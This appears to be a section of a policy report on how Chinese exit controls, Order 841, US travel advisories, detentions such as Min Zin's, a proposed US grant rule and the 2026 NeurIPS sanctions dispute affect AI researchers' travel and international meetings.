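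Later accounts disagree about when the controls began. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, published in May 2026, dates them to "earlier this year", which is a year too late. The Information dates Osawa and Liu's article to 14 March 2025, and The Next Web itself places the episode shortly after R1 came out. DeepSeek's staff had therefore been under these limits for more than a year before reports of wider controls appeared. The wrong date makes the limits look like the first step in a sudden clampdown in spring 2026.

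It is less clear who was behind the policy. Osawa and Liu attribute it to company executives, while NDTV describes the government as tightening its rules on the company. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* found that nobody had confirmed whether management or the state imposed it, or how many people it affected. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time and High-Flyer about 200, so it affected at most a few hundred people and probably far fewer. Officials in Zhejiang were vetting potential investors before letting them meet DeepSeek's managers, so the state was clearly taking a close interest in the company. A firm in that position might collect its engineers' passports after only a hint from officials.

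### The exit ban on Manus's founders

On 25 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving the country. They are the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao. Manus began in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy it for about $2 billion. According to Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, had summoned both men to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign direct investment rules, then told them they could not leave China.

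Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures 'Second DeepSeek' Manus After Meta Acquisition* cites three people for the summons to the meeting but only two for the instruction not to leave China, which was to last while regulators reviewed the deal. The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* reports that Manus's co-founders could still travel within China and that the company was looking for legal help.

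A reporter from Agence France-Presse asked about the ban at the foreign ministry's briefing the next day. The spokesperson, Lin Jian, said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban Involving Manus* (2026). He neither confirmed nor denied the ban, and the foreign ministry was not the agency conducting the review.

In April the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the purchase. The order confirms the investigation and makes an exit ban more plausible, but it doesn't confirm the ban. That month, Fortune (2026) still attributed the claim of a ban to the Financial Times, and added that Beijing routinely stops people from leaving when they may face investigation. A month later, *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) stated the ban as fact without giving a new source.

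The case concerns a takeover, and nothing in it suggests that officials wanted to keep anyone from a scientific meeting. It is relevant to Chinese researchers who live abroad because Xiao and Ji, who were based in Singapore, could not return there after coming to Beijing. A Chinese scientist at a foreign laboratory might reasonably consider that before accepting an invitation to speak in China, especially if the laboratory has just bought something from a Chinese company.

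### Approval for staff at private firms, and for their families

Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that government agencies had begun to require some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. The full text, which appeared in The Edge Singapore as *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private*, relies on anonymous sources. They said the authorities had selected founders, researchers and executives for their importance to the country, not just for their seniority or employer. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment.

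Some private-sector engineers already had to report foreign trips, but did not necessarily need approval for them. State-owned companies have long kept the passports of senior executives and Communist Party officials, so the rule was new in that it reached private businesses. Bloomberg's sources did not know how many people the rule would cover, how senior they would be, or which roles officials might add.

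The Next Web's version of this story says researchers at these firms surrender their passports to their employers. Bloomberg mentions passport custody only at state-owned enterprises. The Next Web may have had other information, but it cites Bloomberg for the expansion and seems to have merged Bloomberg's story with the earlier reports about DeepSeek. The safer conclusion is that by May 2026 people at several private firms needed approval to travel abroad, and that the evidence for passport custody at a private AI company is still mostly about DeepSeek.

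On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the requirement now extended to some specialists' families. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), written for Taiwanese readers, reports that some spouses and children of senior people in AI and semiconductors needed government approval even for a short trip. It was not a blanket ban, and Bloomberg could not establish whether the same rule applied to every restricted specialist's family. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), two people told Bloomberg that agencies had informed several specialists about approval for relatives, and Bloomberg's sources expected the list of restricted people to grow. The Korean article *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026) gives the same account and includes no official comment.

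These reports in Chinese, Ukrainian and Korean all retell one article, so they don't independently confirm it. The overall trend is better supported, because The Wall Street Journal, The Information, the Financial Times and Bloomberg each broke a different part of the story, and the parts are consistent. But Bloomberg is the only source for the claim that private-sector staff and families need approval to travel, and no outlet has published a notice, a form or a list of names.

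The rule that engineers' families must ask before traveling abroad also suggests that officials are concerned about more than conversations at conferences. An engineer's child is unlikely to know how the company trains its models. But an engineer who plans to take a job in California will probably want to bring the family, so the rule gives the authorities early warning of a possible departure.

### What Order 841 permits

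Premier Li Qiang signed Order 841, and the government published it on 31 July 2026. The official announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), focuses on safety warnings for tourists and mentions the new grounds for stopping people only as refined "restrictive measures". Of the order's 19 articles, those that matter most to scientists are near the beginning. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) prints them in Chinese with an edited machine translation.

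Article 4 sets out three grounds for an exit ban:

1. The police have detained the person for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally. Immigration authorities may then stop the person from leaving for six months to three years after the penalty ends.
2. The person has broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests. A ministry or a provincial government may impose a ban of the same length, counted from the person's return.
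3. The person has violated rules on export control, technology import and export, or similar matters, in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The commerce ministry or another central authority may impose a ban, and the article sets no term for it.

The third ground, the one that worries technology companies, requires both a violation and a possible danger. Some summaries merge these conditions. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, opens with bans on people "deemed to endanger" industrial or technological security and mentions the violation only in the next sentence. Song and Guan insist that both conditions must be met, so on their reading nobody can lose the right to leave solely because of their occupation or employer.

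That protection is weaker than it sounds. The first ground applies only after the police have imposed a penalty, but the third mentions no earlier penalty or court judgment, so it appears to let a ministry find the violation and impose the ban in one step. "May endanger" is also a low standard, and the list of rules a person can break is open-ended.

Under Article 6, the authority that imposes a ban must give the person written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the available remedies, which the article doesn't name. It need not do so if notice could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". Song and Guan say the notice requirement improves predictability, and in ordinary cases it probably does. An AI engineer is in a worse position, because an authority that bans someone to protect national technology can easily cite security as a reason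 not to give notice. The border officer then tells the engineer only what the authority's notice to the border contains, so the engineer may first learn of the ban at the airport and never learn the reason.

Article 3 requires travellers to give true and lawful reasons for a trip, and officers may ask for documents and electronic data to check them. Whoever writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy and must help the authorities verify it. The article does not limit these duties to hosts inside China, though an official in Beijing would probably struggle to make a small charity in London cooperate. The authorities can more easily act against the traveller. If the materials are false, they can refuse to issue documents or to let the person leave.

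The order also regulates commercial intermediaries, which must register with the local immigration authority. An organiser who only answers general questions without charge should be exempt, since Song and Guan exclude such non-profit consultation. The rules probably do cover a travel agent in Beijing who prepares the delegates' applications for a fee.

Under Article 5, foreigners who lie on a Chinese visa application or at the border may be banned from entering China for one to five years, and officials may turn away foreigners on China's countermeasures list or its lists of unreliable and malicious entities. These rules also apply to Chinese-born scientists who have become American citizens, because Chinese citizens who settle abroad and voluntarily take another nationality automatically lose their Chinese nationality. Song and Guan warn that people who keep using an old Chinese passport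 or identity card are now more likely to be caught, because officials can compare travel records with household registration.

### Why the approval requirement probably rests on something else

Song and Guan conclude that Order 841 creates no general system of exit approval. The timing supports their conclusion, since DeepSeek's staff lost the use of their passports sixteen months before the government published the order, and Bloomberg reported pre-approval at other private firms two months before publication. The order also provides little basis for the rule on families. Song and Guan note that it does not automatically extend restrictions to relatives who apply for residence or nationality abroad, and none of the grounds in Article 4 covers marriage to an engineer.

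The best candidate for a legal basis in published law is Article 12(5) of the 2012 Exit and Entry Administration Law, which is older than Order 841. It lets central authorities stop a citizen whose departure they decide "may endanger national security or interests", even if the citizen has committed no violation. An official could use this clause to stop an engineer considered too valuable to lose, even if Order 841 did not apply. The assurance that occupation alone is not a ground for stopping someone may therefore be true of the new order but not of the 2012 law, which ranks above it. Agencies could also use the clause to enforce an approval rule, by telling specialists to ask before travelling and formally banning those who don't from leaving.

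State employees are subject to separate rules on private travel, including who approves it and who holds their passports. These rules can extend to universities because Chinese law counts managers in publicly funded education and research as public officials. The head of a state laboratory is probably covered, while a postdoctoral researcher with no managerial duties may not be. An engineer at a private company normally isn't, unless the company does classified work. Contracts, company rules or an informal request from an official that a manager would find hard to refuse could still restrict such an engineer's travel, but no agency has explained which of these it uses.

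A separate regulation on outbound investment, which China published on 1 June 2026 and which took effect on 1 July, limits what companies may do with their staff. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* quotes the clause on personnel, which restricts sending technical staff abroad, organising people to work there, training them across borders and "providing technical guidance across borders". The clause applies in relation to exports that China prohibits. The regulation seems to be State Council Order 837, which Song and Guan advise companies to read together with Order 841.

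The clause is aimed at moves like Manus's, in which a team leaves and takes its knowledge with it. It should not cause problems for a company that sends one employee to present a published paper, because the paper is already public. How it applies to unpublished work is less certain, since "technical guidance" could mean a long secondment or an afternoon spent answering another laboratory's questions in detail.

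### An invitation to describe unpublished safety tests

Suppose the organisers of a safety dialogue in London invite an engineer from a private AI company in Hangzhou. They want to hear about unpublished tests of whether the company's newest model can break into a hospital's network with its safeguards removed.

An AI engineer in China who is invited to a meeting in London first has to find out whether pre-approval applies. Bloomberg's sources said agencies informed people individually, so the engineer may already know. If pre-approval is required, the request goes to the authorities with no published deadline, and the organisers can't tell whether an answer will come before the meeting. If it isn't required, the employer still has to agree, and the advice of 2025 discouraged visits to American allies such as Britain. A manager can easily refuse, because the company may be blamed for a leak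 but won't be blamed for missing the meeting.

Song and Guan recommend that key technical staff confirm in advance whether their material falls within a controlled scope and keep a record of the review. For this talk, the engineer could separate the material into the test design, the scores, and the working attack code, along with whatever the code reveals about the model. The design is the easiest to clear, since a company might publish it anyway. The code is the riskiest, and a sensible host wouldn't want it presented. The scores fall in between because they reveal how capable an unreleased model is but not how the company built it.

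An AI specialist who leaves their laptop in China when traveling could still transfer controlled technology abroad. Song and Guan list oral communication, remote access and cloud storage alongside portable devices as possible ways of moving such technology across the border. A careless answer in an informal conversation abroad could count as a transfer, as could one given on a video call from the office.

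The organisers then write the letter of invitation. A short, accurate letter with the dates, host and subject is safer than one that misleadingly calls the event a workshop on machine learning to spare the guest attention at home. A misleading letter would be a bad idea under Article 3, because the engineer would be presenting it to officers who can ask to see the emails. The letter need not name the other guests unless somebody asks.

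At the airport, border officers will stop the engineer if an authority has notified them of a ban. Otherwise the engineer flies to London, and most of the legal risk comes afterwards. If the talk went beyond what the company cleared and officials decide that it broke export rules, the third ground in Article 4 lets a ministry keep the engineer in China indefinitely. If they treat the disclosure as a national security offence committed abroad, the ban lasts up to three years from the engineer's return. Either ban would block travel to later meetings, so an engineer who hopes to attend them has good reason to say less at this one, even with all the paperwork in order.

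### Beijing's reasons and the objections to them

The government has not publicly defended the reported limits on AI staff, so accounts of its reasons come from the same unnamed people who described the limits. Timsina relayed concerns that specialists might reveal confidential information about China's progress and that a foreign government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Other accounts add a concern that American companies might buy Chinese technology or hire away the people who make it.

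The fear of detention has a clear precedent in Canada's detention of a Huawei executive at Washington's request during Trump's first term. That is a decent reason to advise a chief executive against travelling to the United States or a close ally, but it does little to justify controlling an ordinary researcher's family holidays or trips to neutral countries.

Leaks are a more general worry, which Western laboratories share. DeepSeek's case is a little odd because the company gives its models away, as The Decoder pointed out. But a company can publish a finished model and still keep its failed experiments, training methods and plans secret, and these are the things that come up in informal conversation. Case-by-case approval is a milder response to this risk than a ban on all travel, as long as officials approve some trips.

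Poaching seems to have been a smaller problem than the controls imply, at least before they began. The Decoder described a study of 201 DeepSeek researchers, of whom only 15 were working at American institutions. Of the 49 with experience in the United States, seven had stayed there long term. Officials could answer that DeepSeek was obscure when most of these people chose where to work, and that foreign recruiters are far more interested in its staff now. They could also argue that losing three or four key people would hurt a company of 130.

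Critics of Order 841 mainly object that it is vague. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told Agence France-Presse that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders would learn how China uses the power only from actual cases. He pointed to exit bans on foreigners as a sign of how broadly China could apply the order. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University thought the rules "send a message" about leaks. The two comments are connected, because a vague rule makes people careful even in cases officials never intended to pursue.

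The unpublished approval system is even vaguer. If officials choose people by their importance to the country, a researcher can't tell which paper or promotion will lead to the notice. Officials might also treat an invitation to a prominent safety dialogue as a sign of importance.

The other common objection is that the limits will drive away the people they are meant to keep. Bloomberg argued in May that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose between staying home and leaving earlier in their careers, before they are considered valuable enough to restrict. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* also warned that the limits could backfire. Damien Ma, director of the think tank Carnegie China, told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent.

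China's more serious loss may be researchers who are already abroad and decide not to return. Around 40 per cent of the DeepSeek researchers with American experience had moved from China to the United States and back. They brought home foreign training and contacts, and they returned when doing so did not obviously mean giving up the freedom to leave. A doctoral student in California weighing an offer from Hangzhou now has to consider a rule that might one day also cover a spouse and children. It is too early to know whether many will stay away because of it. By early December 2026 the report about families was little more than two months old, and decisions about where to work take longer than that to show up in data.

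## Security warnings, and what keeps Western researchers away from meetings in China

In 2025, Chinese officials advised their leading AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States. American and British officials advise their researchers about travel to China, mostly in public, and rarely forbid a trip. Their advice describes how travellers might lose data or be unable to return home, and leaves the decision to the traveller or, more often, to an employer.

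### Warnings about spying on researchers

In July 2022 the heads of the FBI and MI5, Britain's domestic security service, jointly warned business and university leaders in London that China's government was trying to acquire their technology. MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said in October 2023 that people working for China had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. Such an approach often starts with a message on a networking site offering paid consulting or a speaking trip, and the request for something confidential comes later. Conference speakers are easy to find because the programme lists their names, employers and subjects.

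Britain's National Protective Security Authority, which is part of MI5, runs a campaign for academics called Trusted Research. It advises researchers attending conferences to find out who is behind an invitation, decide before they leave how much unpublished work they will discuss, and take only the devices and data they need.

China's Ministry of State Security, which handles foreign intelligence and counterespionage, has run a public WeChat account since August 2023. In September 2024 the ministry warned students with access to sensitive research that foreign spies might use romance to recruit them.

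These general warnings don't concern any particular AI event, and they are hard to apply at one because a stranger asking about unpublished work is a classic warning sign but is also normal at a poster session. If scientists from both countries have absorbed the same advice, each has reason to be suspicious when the other asks questions.

The State Department's *Travel advisory* (2026) for China tells Americans to assume that Chinese security services can read any email, text or social media post they send to or from the country. It extends the warning to messages on Chinese apps "even when you are in another country, including the United States". An organiser who arranges a safety dialogue over WeChat should therefore assume that Chinese authorities know the guest list and agenda before anyone travels.

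Hong Kong has the riskiest device rule. On 23 March 2026, the city's government made it a crime, in national security cases, to refuse police a password or help with decryption. According to the State Department, the rule covers everyone in Hong Kong, including passengers who are only changing planes. An engineer whose laptop gives access to an unreleased model could have to choose between breaking a promise to an employer and breaking the law. Leaving that laptop at home avoids the problem with little inconvenience.

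### The American travel advisory

The State Department's current advisory, issued on 4 September 2026, puts mainland China at Level 2, "exercise increased caution", on a scale that runs up to Level 4, "do not travel". Telangana Today's *US State Department flags surveillance, arrest risks for Americans in China* (2026) noted that the level had not changed and that the office of the president's envoy for hostage affairs had publicised the update.

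The stated reasons have grown, however. OSAC's *Travel Advisory*, an earlier notice from the department's security bureau, recorded the shift to Level 2 and attributed it to arbitrary enforcement of local laws, including exit bans. The September text adds the risk of unjust arrest or detention but keeps the same level, so an employer whose travel policy depends only on the level would have noticed no difference.

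In the new text, the State Department warns that China's security laws put Americans at risk even for "routine business, research, or expression in the public domain". Chinese officials can classify documents, data or statistics as state secrets after the fact, so a dataset that was public when a visitor downloaded it may not be safe to carry. The department lists academics among the people who have been interrogated, detained or expelled.

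The department also names groups whom Chinese authorities may single out. Several of them are common in AI safety:

- US citizens of Chinese heritage, and permanent residents too
- people with current or former connections to the US government
- anyone travelling on a US government-funded programme
- people with ties to American companies that are in business disputes in China

A researcher who once tested models for a government institute belongs to the second group, and a professor whose federal grant pays for the flight may belong to the third. The fourth was written with business travellers in mind, but a Meta scientist invited to speak in Shanghai might reasonably consult a lawyer about it, because Beijing ordered Meta in April to undo its purchase of Manus.

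### The detention of Min Zin

Academics worry most about the case of Min Zin, a US citizen born in Myanmar who runs a think tank about that country. Chinese authorities detained him on 3 June 2026 when he arrived at Kunming airport, in the southwestern province of Yunnan, as NPR's *China arrests a U.S. scholar with a history of Myanmar activism* (2026) reports, citing diplomats and other unnamed sources. His think tank's China Desk publishes detailed analyses of Chinese infrastructure investments in Myanmar, according to Scholars at Risk (2026), a network that defends threatened academics.

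Lin Jian, the spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said on 12 June that the authorities had lawfully taken "criminal compulsory measures" on suspicion of espionage that endangered national security. ABC News (2026) reported that Lin gave no details of the evidence but said China had notified the US consulate in Guangzhou. Under Chinese law, these measures range from bail to formal arrest, so the statement did not show how far the case had gone.

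Min Zin's visa and invitation did not protect him. A US official told Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, that he held a valid Chinese visa, had used it before to attend academic conferences, and had travelled this time because China's government invited him to another. NPR's sources said the invitation came from a Chinese academic institution. Both accounts may be right, since an invitation from a state university could be described either way.

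In August Secretary of State Marco Rubio determined that China was holding Min Zin wrongfully, which allows the US government to put more resources into freeing him. Human Rights Watch's *Research Is Not a Crime* (2026) had called for that step in June. China's embassy in Washington rejects the determination and says its judicial authorities handle cases according to law.

In December, Chinese authorities told Min Zin's wife, Sylvia Zin, that they had moved him to a criminal detention centre in Yunnan, according to *China moves US scholar Min Zin to criminal detention facility* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan. His supporters believe the authorities had until then held him under residential surveillance at a designated location, a form of detention without charge. The move suggests that China will prosecute him, though the charge is not publicly known. US officials have reported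 no progress so far. President Trump is due to meet Xi Jinping at the G20 summit in Florida later in December.

China has held a second scientist, Youlin Chen, even longer, since November 2024. Chen is a Chinese-born seismologist and US citizen who specialises in detecting North Korean nuclear tests. The State Department also considers this detention wrongful.

Neither man works on AI. Min Zin studied Chinese interests in a neighbouring civil war, and Chen's specialty has an obvious intelligence use, so their cases are fairly weak evidence of the risk to somebody who presents a paper on image recognition. They are more relevant to somebody who studies how language models help with cyberattacks, because that subject is close to national security in any country. Scholars at Risk calls such detentions of US citizens rare. Chong Ja Ian, the Singapore political scientist who criticised Order 841,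 told Agence France-Presse that the Min Zin case showed that the range of people China might stop from leaving could be wide "and potentially arbitrary" (interview carried by The New Indian Express).

### Exit bans on foreigners

Min Zin is in custody, whereas a foreigner under an exit ban can usually stay in a hotel and make phone calls but can't leave China. The State Department says China has used these bans to make people take part in government or Communist Party investigations, to settle civil disputes in favour of Chinese citizens, to pressure relatives abroad to return, and to gain leverage over foreign governments. Some bans over business disputes have lasted for years. People may discover a ban only at the airport, and they may have no court in which to contest it.

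Most of these purposes are unrelated to what a visitor says at a conference. A scientist could give an uncontroversial talk and then be unable to leave China because an uncle is under investigation or an employer owes money. Checking for family and company disputes before accepting the invitation is therefore a better precaution than preparing the talk carefully.

Naturalised Americans from China face added risks because China doesn't recognise dual nationality. The State Department has received reports of Chinese officials refusing to accept travellers' US citizenship because they hadn't formally given up their Chinese citizenship. Authorities may impose an exit ban until the paperwork is complete. Someone who enters on a Chinese travel document may get no help from US consular officers. The department strongly encourages these travellers to enter on a US passport with a Chinese visa, although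 that hasn't always worked.

Rights groups estimate that from a dozen to hundreds of Americans are unjustly detained in China, including people under coercive exit bans, according to The Jerusalem Post. The range is too wide for estimating a particular traveller's risk. China says it has no wrongful detentions.

### Chinese visas for Americans

Getting into China is comparatively easy for Americans. They generally need a visa before travelling, but most can apply for a ten-year, multiple-entry tourist visa. The main difficulty is choosing the right visa. The State Department warns that activities a traveller's visa doesn't allow can lead to fines, detention or deportation. Tourist visas don't permit work, and Chinese authorities may treat volunteering or a public performance as work even if it is unpaid. A researcher who plans to lecture should ask the host which visa fits and not rely on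 an old tourist visa.

The exceptions to the visa requirement are narrow. Americans can visit the island of Hainan for up to 30 days without a visa, for purposes that include tourism, temporary commercial activities and exhibitions. Academic conferences aren't on the department's list. Visa-free transit is allowed only in designated places, and the rules change often. Chinese border officers can refuse entry without giving a reason, and in practice American officers can too.

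Americans invited to Beijing worry mostly about being prevented from leaving China, while Chinese applicants for US visas face delays from technology checks and administrative processing.

### Employers and state governments

A single case can change a company's travel policy. In July 2025 China imposed an exit ban on Chenyue Mao, a Shanghai-born US citizen and banker at Wells Fargo in Atlanta. NTD's *US Issues Warning to Americans in China Amid Detention Concerns* reports that the bank suspended employee travel to China in response. China let Mao leave after months of negotiations between the two governments.

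Private employers seldom publish their travel rules, and AI companies have more reason than most to keep secret what their staff may carry abroad. Public bodies' rules are easier to check. In November 2024 Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, ordered state agencies and public universities to stop employees travelling to China for work. A professor at a public university in Austin therefore can't attend a workshop in Beijing on university business, but one at a private university in Houston needs only a dean's approval. Federal employees have to follow their own agency's policy, which covers both personal and official trips.

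Device rules are usually milder. Many universities lend travellers a clean laptop with only what they need for the trip, and staff wipe it afterwards. This is inconvenient, but it deals with the risk of copied hard drives and still lets researchers give their talks.

### The proposed ban on federal money for work with China

Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA, and scientists using its grants, from bilateral collaboration with China. *OMB's Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance (2026)*, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed on 29 May, would apply a similar ban to federal grants in general. OMB made the proposal with 41 other departments and agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026).

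Section 200.220 of the proposed rule would stop grant recipients from spending federal money on any "bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with a country or organisation that the rule covers, as quoted in Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework* (2026). For conferences, the word "multilateral" matters at least as much as the extension to new agencies, because the Wolf Amendment covers only bilateral work and so leaves room for meetings attended by several countries. Even so, NASA turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference at one of its centres in 2013. It reversed the decision after Frank Wolf, the congressman behind the amendment, objected that the law did not require it. Under the new wording, an official who turned them away would have a better argument that the law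 did require it.

The ban would cover travel, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney, along with research, technical assistance and allocable indirect costs, meaning the share of a university's overheads charged to the grant. Covered entities include those that a covered country owns or controls and those affiliated with its military, intelligence or security services. Most Chinese universities are state institutions, so they would probably count. A private AI company might not, in which case a professor could use a grant to visit a start-up in Hangzhou but not a state university in the same city.

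How the clause would apply to a particular trip depends on who organises the event and who pays. On a plain reading of the wording:

| Trip by an American professor | Would the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Workshop in Beijing run by a state university, paid from a federal grant | Almost certainly |
| The same workshop, paid for by a private foundation | Not to the fare, though any overheads charged to a grant could be a problem |
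| Safety dialogue in Europe with a Chinese state university as co-host, paid from a federal grant | Probably, because it is a multilateral activity with a covered entity |
| Large conference run by an American non-profit, with Chinese authors present, paid from a federal grant | Unclear; it depends on whether attending together is an activity "with" their universities |

The proposal in the last row would affect the most people. A grants office could refuse a trip while it waited for guidance, because the proposal would let agencies end or suspend discretionary awards at any time on the basis of agency "interest", according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The proposal would also significantly narrow the conference costs that any grant can cover, so some researchers could lose funding even for a trip that involved no Chinese institution.

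OMB received nearly half a million comments on the whole proposal, according to Song's ProPublica article *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (2026). The Washington Post analysed 50,000 of them and found about 88 per cent negative, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). Many of these comments were probably about other parts of the proposal, such as the power it gives political appointees over peer review, so the figure doesn't measure support for working with China. Tobin Smith of AAU, the research universities' association, did comment on working with China, telling the Post that some members of Congress still believe the United States has "a monopoly on knowledge", although it no longer leads in many areas of science.

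As of early December 2026, the proposed OMB rule is not in force. Trump signed a stopgap funding law on 2 September that stops OMB from finalising it, or anything substantially similar, until 11 December. The law passed 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026), but it also kept the government open, so the votes don't show how many members object to a ban on work with China. *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (McLean, 2026) still described the rule as a proposal on 7 December. After the block ends, OMB would still have to issue a final rule, although some press reports said the rule would take effect in December.

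Some agencies are writing parts of OMB's proposed grants rule into their own policies, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal by an association of biologists that opposes the rule. By contrast, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of academic computer science, removed the provisions in its draft guidance that rested solely on OMB's proposal. That may not help researchers who work with China. In July, according to a report in the magazine Science relayed by Global Times, the NSF had separately moved to ban collaboration between scientists it funds and many Chinese research institutions. A restriction with its own legal basis could survive even if OMB's rule never takes effect.

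### The American absence from Macau

Visa rules can lower attendance at a meeting even if every delegate can get a visa. In June 2026 Macau, a Chinese special administrative region, hosted tourism ministers from APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies. The State Department said it would send no "high-level participants" because China requires American diplomats to get a visa before entering Macau to help a US citizen in trouble. The United States has no consulate in the city and handles emergencies there from Hong Kong.

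The State Department says that such a visa can take a week or longer, even in an emergency. It rates Macau at Level 3, "reconsider travel", one level above the mainland. The department had repeatedly asked China to relax the visa requirement, and proposed "a positive way forward" after Macau was chosen to host the tourism meeting. China rejected the proposal, according to the American statement quoted in *US skips senior representation at tourism meeting, citing visa dispute* (Shaw, 2026). The meeting went ahead with a full agenda.

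It isn't clear how much of the American delegation stayed away. *US delegation snubs Apec meeting in Macau* (Dang, 2026) pointed out that the statement did not mention lower-level officials, and The Edge Singapore could not establish the level of representation. Washington also applied its principle selectively. Trump went to Shenzhen, on the mainland, for the APEC leaders' summit in November, while China was holding Min Zin and Chen. A government that wants a meeting badly enough will attend it despite a consular dispute. The United States gave up little by making its point at a tourism conference, and the same might be true of a technical meeting on AI standards.

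If scientists are invited to a meeting in Macau, a university insurer may refuse to cover them because of the travel advisory level, even though the level was raised over a dispute about diplomats' paperwork.

### Whether the warnings prevent more harm than they cause

The argument for the warnings begins with the severity of detention, which is rare but may take years of a researcher's life. Skipping a workshop in Shanghai means missing only a few days of conversation, so even a very small chance of detention can justify staying home, particularly for someone who has worked for a government or has relatives in a legal dispute in China. A history of safe trips isn't much reassurance either, since Min Zin had visited for conferences before without trouble.

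Critics worry about losing contact that would have been harmless. Human Rights Watch blames China's repression, not the warnings, for leaving policymakers and everyone else knowing less about the country. A scientist who stays away because of a warning loses the same knowledge. China Daily, a state newspaper, quotes academics critical of the American grant rule who fear a "near-complete decoupling" of the two scientific communities (China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026)), though the newspaper has an obvious interest in that message.

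Neither side has the numbers it needs, because a successful warning leaves no stolen files or arrests to count, and there is no record of conversations that never took place. Security services know about cases they can't publish, which is a reason to take them seriously, but they hear mostly about contacts that went wrong. Some American scientists and policy specialists still take part in events in Beijing. Daniel Castro of ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, presented at a symposium there on AI and international security on 8 July, five weeks after the arrest in Kunming, according to ITIF's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2026). The announcement doesn't make clear whether he took part in person or remotely.

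Security warnings are much easier to justify when they change what people carry or say than when they keep people at home. Taking a clean laptop and agreeing in advance which results to keep private prevents most of the losses the security services describe, and the meeting still happens. Such precautions don't prevent detention or exit bans, but those risks vary so much from person to person that individual advice makes more sense than a blanket rule like the one Wells Fargo reportedly adopted. A Chinese-born American who used to work at a national laboratory runs a good deal more risk than a British statistician with no ties to China or to any government, who probably runs very little.

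Even well-targeted advice has a drawback. The State Department gives its strongest warnings to Americans of Chinese heritage, who include many of those who speak Chinese, know the institutions and can tell when a Chinese colleague is being frank. If they follow the advice and others don't, the Americans who attend will understand less of what they hear.

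## The 2026 dispute over sanctions at the NeurIPS conference

In March 2026, NeurIPS published a sanctions clause that would have kept authors at several Chinese companies from presenting papers in Sydney, even if they had Australian visas and permission to leave China. In response, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a government-affiliated body for scientists and engineers, stopped paying for scholars to attend. It kept to that decision after NeurIPS corrected the clause later that month.

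### Why American law applies in Sydney

The NeurIPS Foundation, which runs the conference, is a California non-profit. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces US sanctions and forbids "US persons" to deal with anyone on the SDN list. "US persons" includes organisations set up under American law as well as individual Americans, so the foundation must comply wherever it holds the conference. Holding it in Sydney changes which country issues the visas, but the foundation still reviews the submissions, publishes the papers and takes the registration fees.

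Some researchers wanted the foundation to leave US jurisdiction, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. That would mean registering it in another country, a much bigger step than holding the conference abroad. Even that might not be enough, because American chairs and reviewers would still be US persons and would have to avoid any paper by a sanctioned author.

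### From the handbook to the apology

NeurIPS released its handbook for authors and reviewers on 23 March. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned analysis published five days later, reproduces the original clause, which classed peer review, editing and publishing as "services" that the foundation could not provide to "individuals representing sanctioned institutions". A link led to OFAC's general search tool, which covers several kinds of restriction, including some unrelated to publishing. The Wire China understood the ban to extend to collaborators, so a student at an unlisted university might have been unable to publish a paper because of a co-author at Huawei.

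The China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, responded on 25 March by calling on all Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it, according to Guangming Daily's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026). The CCF said it would drop NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences and journals if the conference did not promptly correct its mistake. This was a serious threat because Chinese universities use the catalogue in promotions and performance reviews.

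Researchers outside China also refused to review. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to any listed institution, announced on 26 March a decision not to review for NeurIPS that year. According to an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), Tencent researchers Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng declined senior roles, and Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois, a reviewer since 2020, for the first time declined to review.

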